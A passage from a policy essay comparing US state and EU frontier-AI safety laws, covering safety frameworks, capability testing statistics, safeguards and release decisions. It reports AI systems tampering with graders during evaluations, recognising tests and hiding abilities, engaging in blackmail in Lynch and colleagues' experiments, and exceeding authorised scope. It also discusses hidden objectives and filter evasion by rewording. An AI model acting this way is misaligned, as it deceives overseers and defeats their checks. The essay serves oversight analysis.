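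Illinois requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official can refuse the change. Alder could drop its two-person rule and write that its competitors don't have one and that the rule slows its engineers down.

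The 30-day period also leaves a gap. Suppose Alder drops the two-person rule on 1 March, releases a new model on 10 March and publishes the revised framework on 31 March. Anyone who checks the framework on launch day will read a promise that Alder has already withdrawn. Alder would break the ban on false statements if it told a customer that the rule was still in force, but it is less clear that leaving the old text online would break the ban. OpenAI has adopted the 30-day period. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a better rule, which requires the company to publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed. A legislature could copy that rule with almost no burden on developers.

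### Why a careful company might promise less

Alder's lawyers have a reason to prefer their own clause, since ten vague promises would cost the company almost nothing in fines. Suppose instead that the framework contained ten promises as precise as the security team's, and Alder had a 5 percent chance each year of missing each one through ordinary mishaps, such as a contractor finishing a test late. If the mishaps are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, expected fines are at most 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $500,000 a year.

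A $500,000 penalty is small for a company with $2 billion in revenue, and a court would probably impose much less than the maximum for a late test. Alder would worry more about an investigation and bad headlines. It can avoid most of that risk by promising less, and the competitor that promises most becomes the easiest to sue. So a duty to comply can encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer found a similar problem with making firms carry out their plans.

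Precise promises also help the company that makes them. Anthropic says its voluntary policy led it to build stronger safeguards, including more accurate filters for dangerous biological content, because staff had to treat the safeguards as conditions for a launch. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because a manager arguing to delay a launch would get much more help from a specific written condition than from a promise of "appropriate protections".

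### A legal document and a voluntary one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The framework also sets out capability tiers and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said it would keep its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. It also argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments as models improved or competition grew.

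Two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy with version 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. It now commits to delaying highly capable models in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them.

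Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. And it doubted that any company could meet the most demanding security standards alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels of safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

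*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the pledge had always had an exception. The first version covered only an extreme emergency. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund also say the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause.

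Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but they came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. They also liked that Anthropic added a public list of safety goals and a report on overall risk every three to six months. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure.

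The episode is evidence that demanding promises are hard to sustain under competition. It is only weak evidence that legal duties make companies promise less, because Anthropic didn't give liability under SB 53 as a reason for the change. Anthropic published the change and its reasons even though SB 53's rule on revisions didn't require it to, at least if we accept how the company divides its documents. The pledge was in its voluntary policy, and it had chosen a different document to comply with the law.

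OpenAI (2026) made a similar division when it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It describes the document as meeting "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and other unconventional weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each category has three tiers except harmful manipulation, which has none. In the second tier for weapons, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In the third, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

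OpenAI makes one fairly firm promise, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and it documents why it considers the risk acceptable. An inspector could ask for that document but would find it harder to show that OpenAI had reached the wrong answer, because the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

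Alongside this, OpenAI still has its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it calls "the foundation" of its approach. The framework tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI says it keeps both documents because the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold. The company also wants to use it to advance the science of managing severe risks and to keep up with changes in its own practices.

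These are reasonable grounds for having two documents. A company can try out an ambitious idea in a voluntary policy without creating a promise that a prosecutor could enforce, and if every public aspiration were legally binding, companies would probably publish fewer of them. The legal document can also cover more risks. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer mentions radiological and nuclear risks or cyber operations, but the compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December, covers all of them. The law seems to have kept a published plan for those risks in place after the company's priorities changed.

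The disadvantage is that the promises people care about most may be in the document that is harder to enforce. The boundary between the two documents can also be unclear. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and its legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment. If OpenAI departed from that appendix, it could argue that the Preparedness Framework isn't its framework under SB 53. A state could answer that the legal document had incorporated the appendix. Illinois could add that its statute defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls it. The ban on false statements also covers voluntary policies, but it doesn't help much with abandoned promises, because a promise that a company made sincerely and later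 withdrew wasn't false at the time.

### Drafting against vagueness

New York's "in detail" is the simplest improvement on California's wording, but someone has to decide how much detail is enough. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the law gives a new state office rulemaking power. If that power extends to the contents of frameworks, the office could require each commitment to identify the models it covers, the action the developer will take, the deadline, the person responsible and the record that will show the action was taken. Only the security team's clause would meet that requirement, and the state still wouldn't have told Alder how to protect its weights.

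A template would also help. METR (2025) released a sample framework, based mainly on the EU Code, with example wording and blanks for a developer to fill in, and put it in the public domain. A regulator could adopt something similar as the default and ask developers to explain any departures. A company that accepted the default would then be no more exposed than its competitors.

A legislature can also require some steps in the statute itself, so that no company gains by leaving them out of its framework. New York's original requirement to designate senior compliance staff was an example. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have voluntarily committed to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. These commitments would also work as legal duties, since they cost little and an inspector could check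 them from board minutes and accounts. Companies would also risk less by making precise promises if the law reduced the penalty for a company that missed one by accident, reported it and put it right. Illinois partly does this by tying the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation.

One sentence in the statute can fix the two-document problem. It should require the framework to contain every commitment the developer relies on to meet its legal duties, and should count any outside material the framework refers to as part of it. Companies could still publish whatever else they liked.

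In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a larger change, under which developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results". A company could no longer comply merely by describing a weak approach and following it. But the agency would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. It would need staff who could win an argument with the company's scientists about those precautions.

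## Requiring tests for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's proposal starts by requiring developers to test their models. The EU also requires testing, but none of the three state laws does. They instead require a developer to describe how it tests and to publish a summary of what it found.

### What each law orders

| | Run tests? | Describe the testing? | Disclose the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
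| California (SB 53) | Only tests that the developer's framework promises | Yes, how the developer "approaches" it | Public summaries at launch |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Only tests that the framework promises | Yes, "in detail", and how the developer "handles" it | Public summaries at launch |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Only tests that the framework promises, from 2028 | Yes, how the developer "approaches" it, from 2028 | Public summaries at launch, in machine-readable form |
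| EU (AI Act and EU Code) | Yes, especially before a model first goes on the market | Yes, in the developer's framework | Mainly to the regulator, in a model report |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer's framework must cover "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, and the developer must comply with its framework. The duty to test therefore comes from the framework the company writes. Alder would break the law by skipping a simulated cyberattack that its framework promises before every launch. But if the framework lets Alder judge a new model by its resemblance to an older one, Alder can probably launch Alder-2 without testing it, provided it publishes a summary of that reasoning. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from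 using its models internally, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to send.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same structure except in the detail it requires.

Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) classifies the Illinois law as a "testing requirement", but the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly follows California's wording and doesn't separately require testing. The duty to publish summaries has no delayed start, but those summaries cover assessments under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until January 2028, so during 2027 the state will in practice depend on the frameworks that developers wrote for California.

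European law requires tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists model evaluation first among four duties that the AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should perform "the necessary model evaluations" and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. That wording is broad, and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds some detail. Its signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a company wouldn't need an elaborate attack simulation for a model that can't write a working program. Signatories must also normally bring in qualified outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External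 Safety Testing* (2025).

A new law should require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, as the EU does. Under the state laws, a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer awkward results to publish. The statute can state the requirement in one sentence and leave the method to a code that officials can revise quickly. But requiring tests helps only if good ones exist, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

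### One evaluation from start to finish

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for dangerous-capability evaluations. It distinguished them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. One example of a dangerous-capability evaluation is a simulated network attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

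Testing starts with a specific description of the feared harm. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test, but "the model takes over a company's network with nobody directing it" is specific enough and matches one of the harms in the state laws.

Testers can't attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the harm. The easiest to run are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes these, but a model can solve single puzzles and still fail at a long attack. AISI therefore also uses The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports AISI's estimate that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it. A simulation can overstate or understate the danger, because a real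 company might have staff who notice the intruder, or it might have much weaker defences than the simulated one.

The next step is elicitation, in which the testers give the model software for running commands, a way to keep notes and plenty of time. AISI, for example, allowed up to 100 million tokens. The testers should also use a version with as few safeguards as possible, since a thief could strip the filters from a stolen copy.

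Before running the model, the testers should fix the number of attempts, because otherwise they could stop when the results look good. They should also read the logs to see how the model succeeded or failed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

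The developer then compares the result with a threshold, or with what people can do without the model. Finally, it writes up the result and how uncertain it is. A useful write-up gives the model version tested, the number of attempts, the resources allowed for each attempt, and how the tasks differ from the real harm.

### What ten attempts can settle

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The apparent doubling of ability is uncertain because ten attempts are very few.

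Let p be the chance that a model takes over the network in a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in ten is

P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. An exact 95 percent interval contains the values of p that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the bottom of the interval is about 7 percent, because a model with that success rate would succeed three or more times in only 2.5 percent of such tests. The top is about 65 percent, because a model with that rate would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5 percent of them. The same calculation gives these intervals:

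| Successes | Attempts | Exact 95 percent interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 to 31 percent |
| 3 | 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| 6 | 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 4 percent |
| 30 | 100 | 21 to 40 percent |

Suppose Alder's framework calls for stronger security once a model can take over such a network in half of its attempts. Neither Mythos result would settle whether a model had crossed that threshold, because both versions would be under it if Alder used the bottom of the interval and over it if Alder used the top. A framework that sets the threshold at "50 percent" without specifying which figure counts leaves that decision until after the results are in. A law can require the developer to specify the figure in advance.

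Ten attempts with each version are also too few to show that the newer one is better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least this size would appear about 37 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). AISI would need a little over 40 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent. But there is other evidence of improvement. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no earlier model had solved it.

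A small test works much better for a coarser threshold. If the threshold in Alder's framework is whether the model can take over the network at all, one genuine success shows that the model has reached it.

Ten failures are much less informative than one success. A model that succeeds in 3 percent of attempts has a 74 percent chance of failing all ten. An attacker who could run it a hundred times would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody stopped him. Developers who report that a model "could not complete" a task should therefore have to report how often they tried and the highest success rate consistent with the result. They can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed. A model that regularly reaches step 30 of 32 is much more worrying than one that stops at step 5, even if neither finishes.

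### Comparing people with and without a model

For biological weapons, developers worry more about how much a model helps a person than about the model acting alone. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some of them with access to AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

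Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect of AI runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A 7-point improvement would have doubled the success rate.

In the trial, about 95 percent of novices with access to a mid-2025 model failed to complete the sequence, so access didn't make most of them competent in the laboratory. This is evidence that a model's good score on written biology questions doesn't translate directly into practical skill.

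The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't show that the models gave no help, because a test can't detect modest improvements when nearly everybody fails. A trial would need roughly 640 people, about four times as many as theirs had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. Their trial also doesn't show what trained scientists could do with the same models.

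The trial is mainly a baseline for later models. It isn't evidence that a stronger model released in late 2026 is safe or dangerous, because it doesn't measure how much models have improved since mid-2025. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with the new model, preferably with more people and some easier tasks that novices complete more often.

### Failures to plan for

A small budget alone can cause *weak elicitation*. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, levelled off early on The Last Ones as its token budget grew, while the newest models' performance rose steeply past a million tokens. A tester who stopped at a million tokens to save money would have missed much of the newest models' ability. Performance was still rising at AISI's budget of 100 million tokens, so the 3 successes in 10 measure only what Mythos Preview could do on that budget, and an attacker with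 a larger one might do better.

The EU Code deals with this more directly than any American law. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories must use methods that match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. These methods can include extra computing during the test, better tools and fine-tuning. The institute also compared the reports of eight developers and found that Anthropic reported some results as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This is a sensible way to imitate a persistent attacker, but it can raise scores a lot. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of single attempts solves it in 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, of groups of five. Two companies could therefore publish scores of 20 and 67 percent for equally capable models. A law should require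 developers to report the number of attempts with every score.

Scoring can matter even more when a model cheats, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the program that marks its work. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Either choice is defensible, because cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task, and finding a way around the rules is itself a skill that matters for loss of control. If a threshold were 40 hours, the scoring rule would decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it. The developer should choose the rule before the test and also publish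 the results under the alternatives.

*Saturated tests* are ones that have become too easy. AISI has been building harder cyber evaluations since 2023, and by May 2026 a single model had finished both of its simulated networks. Once new models finish a simulation nearly every time, it can show that they have passed a certain level of ability but not by how much. A statute that named The Last Ones as the official test would soon be out of date. A safer statute would require the developer to use a test on which the model could have done noticeably better than it did, or else to treat the threshold as crossed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) adds open-ended testing, in which testers look for dangerous abilities that no fixed set of tasks covers.

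*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises it is being tested. It may then act more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or hold back an ability. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several companies engaged in blackmail and other insider threats when their goals conflicted with their instructions. The models could also distinguish test settings from real ones. More realistic tests help, but it is hard to make a simulated company convincing in every detail. The EU Code requires elicitation methods that minimise deception by the model during tests. The state laws don't mention the problem in their rules on assessment, but a drafter could easily require developers to report any sign that a model recognised a test and how they allowed for it.

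*Late results* can miss the summaries that the state laws require before or at launch, because a careful trial with human volunteers can take months. Hong and colleagues published results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, when developers had already moved on to newer models. If Alder launches its model in March and finishes its own trial in June, SB 53 does not clearly require it to add the result to the transparency report unless it releases a new or substantially modified version. The Mythos results also raise the question of whether a score for one version holds for the next, and the developer's own framework determines which changes count as substantial.

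A drafter can fix most of this by requiring the launch report to list unfinished tests with their expected dates, and setting a deadline of perhaps 30 days for publishing each result. In the EU, providers should assess systemic risks continuously, and METR's example framework has a section on updating model reports. Testing can also start earlier. In California, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can do this well before launch without triggering the reporting requirement.

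### Can a test show that a danger is absent?

All of these failures make a clean result less reassuring. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that for some dangers a clean result proves very little, however good the test. A model that hides an objective in every test produces the same results as a model that never had the objective, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

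They accept behavioural testing as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, and often for establishing narrow limits on what it can do. But they object to using it to show that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive people. They also list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that tests can't support, which seems to conflict with their acceptance of narrow capability limits.

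A little probability shows how strong the argument is. Suppose Alder's scientists think there is a 20 percent chance that Alder-2 has some dangerous property, and they have a test that would detect it 80 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8 percent

If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 30 percent, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the property only from 20 percent to about 15 percent. If the model recognises the test and hides the property every time, the detection rate is zero and the chance stays at 20 percent. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is about the second case, and a developer can't tell from the test results alone whether it applies.

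The best reply is that testers can estimate the detection rate. They can train a model to conceal an ability or pursue a hidden objective, give it to colleagues who don't know what is hidden, and measure how often the colleagues find it. Seth and Sankarapu themselves cite a blind exercise like this, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the data. Testers who find nothing can then report how often their methods detect a hidden problem, as is normal in most safety testing. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft and medical devices fail in better understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry.

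I think they are right about hidden objectives, because an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The reply works better for capabilities. A developer can fine-tune its own model on the dangerous task, give it better tools and reward it for success. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the task.

Seth and Sankarapu treat SB 53 as one of the laws that presume access outside verifiers don't have. But SB 53's requirement to summarize assessments and results doesn't oblige a developer to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, so their title overstates what California demands. This doesn't defeat their point about evidence, because they say they are concerned with what outsiders can verify, not with what satisfies the law. They acknowledge that they checked only 4 of the 21 laws and policies in their survey against the primary text,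 although SB 53 was one of the four.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand were deceptive, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which current laws don't give outside verifiers. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that full versions of their tests aren't yet practical on the largest models. They propose a voluntary pilot, which seems right for now.

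A legislature can already treat claims about capabilities differently from claims about hidden objectives and deception. It can order capability tests and treat the results, reported with uncertainty intervals and detection rates, as evidence that a model has or lacks a capability. For hidden objectives and deception, it can require developers to report what they looked for, how they looked and what their methods could have missed. It shouldn't require a certificate that a model has no hidden objectives, because a company couldn't honestly sign one and a regulator couldn't check it.

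## Tying precautions to test results

Alder has to decide how to respond to its test results. Safety frameworks handle this with if-then rules, which tie each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. It helps to write the rules early, before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

### From threshold to release decision

Suppose the tests suggest that Alder-2 may have crossed its biological threshold. Alder decides whether to treat the threshold as crossed. If it does, it applies the safeguards its framework lists for that level and tests those too, perhaps by paying outsiders to try to get past the filters. It then compares the remaining risk with the most it will accept, and decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model.

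A framework has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, because they often will be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. If a framework instead requires proof that a model is dangerous before safeguards apply, a weak test can keep them from ever applying.

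Different safeguards address different problems. Filters, identity checks and account bans limit *misuse* by customers, but they work only while the developer runs the model. Access controls and encryption protect the weights from *theft*. Developers can guard against *loss of control* by limiting what a model can do inside their systems, monitoring its actions, requiring a person to approve risky steps, and keeping a reliable way to stop it. One kind of safeguard can't replace another, because a thief can remove the filters from a stolen copy, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from using the model to help make a pathogen.

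These safeguards also have different deadlines. Misuse filters have to work by launch, and controls on the model's own behaviour have to work by its first internal use. Protection against theft has to start during training, as soon as there are weights worth stealing. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* ties the review of safeguards to deployment or extensive internal use, which may be months too late to protect against theft.

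A figure for one safeguard can also mislead. Suppose Alder's filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests. If attempts are independent, an attacker who rewords his request 100 times has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. If Alder closes an account after three blocked requests, his chance is about 3 percent with one account and 45 percent with 20. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they would probably do better. A framework should therefore set its target for all the misuse safeguards together.

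If the remaining risk is too high, Alder can restrict the release to customers it has vetted, or turn off the dangerous ability for everyone else. Neither works for an open-weight model, because Alder can't recall the copies or control who uses them.

### How far the laws go

| | Safeguards | Release | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Reasonable care to implement appropriate ones | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer must be able to shut the model down |
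| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Appropriate ones to prevent unreasonable risk | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No duty |
| SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act | Those the developer's framework promises | Barred only if the framework bars it | No duty unless the framework promises it |
| EU Code | Enough to make systemic risks acceptable | Barred if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | No general duty |

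As with testing, the three existing state laws require only the safeguards that a developer's framework promises. If Alder's framework says only that it will "consider" a filter before launching a model that crosses the biological threshold, launching without one is probably legal.

New York's legislature originally wanted a stricter rule. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so Alder couldn't have kept a dangerous model for its engineers' other work. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction (a court order to stop) as well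 as penalties. If a person used the model to do harm, the developer would have been responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

A court applying New York's ban would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, so Gluck overstated the provision by calling it "strict liability", which makes a company responsible however careful it was. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, was more accurate in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, where he told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the duties to add safeguards and hold back unsafe models were "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

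Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState, before she and the bill's sponsor reached a compromise. In her signing memo, she complained that the bill wasn't specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban, Cooley confirms. They also removed the separate duty to implement safeguards, and the New York State Senate's amended text lists civil penalties but no injunction. "Deploy" now covers only making a model available to others.

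The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required a developer to be able to promptly stop training a model and shut down every copy under its control. This "kill switch" duty didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, which it could choose itself, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. CSIS calls the duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions and finds it in none of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. A modest version would still be useful, because a company that can't quickly stop its own copies of a model has little protection against loss of control. An inspector could check this ability with a drill.

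Under the EU Code, a signatory must decide, after assessing a model and before launching it, whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. According to the Code's first commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the purpose of the framework is to ensure that systemic risks from signatories' models "are acceptable". The signatory sets its criteria in advance, compares the model with them, leaving a safety margin, and continues development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. METR's sample framework (2025) has a separate step for this decision, called the "risk acceptance determination".

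Alder's criterion might be that no more than one in twenty skilled testers can get past its filters within 40 hours. If three in twenty succeed, Alder can't launch until it improves the filters. This is still partly self-regulation because Alder chose the numbers, but the European Commission can argue that the numbers fall short of the state of the art. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules, including by recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

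### Four decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had stopped mentioning cyber operations two months earlier, so no cyber threshold in that policy could have required the restriction. Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53 did cover cyberattacks, but the company itself set the thresholds and decided whether Mythos had reached them.

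No AI safety law gave an official the power to order the restriction. California could have sued only if Anthropic had broken its own framework, the New York and Illinois laws weren't in force, and the Commission's enforcement powers were four months away. In Washington, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. But on 12 June, CSIS reports, the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, for people who weren't US citizens. Those controls depend on who uses a model, not on whether its safeguards work.

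OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra followed a written threshold more closely. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels: High, which requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical, which also requires them during development. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber abilities, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

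Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Filtering customers' requests wouldn't solve this problem, because it concerns control of the model itself. The decision fits OpenAI's promise in its legal framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, although OpenAI alone judged what was acceptable.

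Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September, against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns help with novel ones. It decided that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so its policy called for the safeguards against known weapons but not the stronger set. Customers got the model on time because Anthropic decided it had not reached CB-2, and no state official had the power to overrule that decision.

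By September the Commission could have demanded information about any of these models that was on the EU market, and could in principle have forced a recall. A model that hasn't been released, like GPT-6.1 Astra, can't be recalled. California had the same power as in April. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the state would have had to prove that the launch broke OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI could have cited its right to make a "holistic judgment".

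### The argument for a legal bar on release

The case for making such decisions compulsory has five premises:

1. Releasing some models would create a risk of catastrophe that outweighs the benefits.
2. Developers can sometimes recognise such a model before releasing it.
3. Some developers would release it anyway.
4. A duty to publish and follow a framework wouldn't reliably stop them.
5. A legal bar would stop enough dangerous releases to justify the harmless ones it delayed.

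Few people dispute the first premise as a claim about possible models. The decisions on Mythos and the two Astra models, in which a company saw a danger and acted before a general release, give the second premise some support.

Those decisions also seem to count against the third premise, because the companies held back without an order. But only two companies made them, and outsiders can't easily count the launches that should have been delayed and weren't. A company also has a financial reason to take too much risk. Suppose Alder is worth $10 billion and Alder-2 has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but Alder can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If the launch would earn Alder $150 million and give its customers another $150 million in benefits, Alder would expect to profit from a release that does far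 more expected harm than good.

The fourth premise follows from how the state laws work. A company's framework can permit the release, and if it doesn't, the company can revise it. If the company instead violates its framework, California can fine it at most $1 million, far less than a $150 million profit. A good framework can still influence a company that wants to behave well, but the bar is mainly meant for companies that don't want to.

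Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. One objection is that regulators don't yet know where to set the threshold. New York's "unreasonable risk" standard left that to a judge, so a developer planning a launch would have had to guess what the judge would later decide. Courts apply reasonableness standards to other dangerous products, but they have decades of accidents and industry practice to draw on. Regulators' uncertainty is a good reason not to write a number into a statute, but a weaker objection to the EU Code's approach, which holds developers to thresholds they set themselves.

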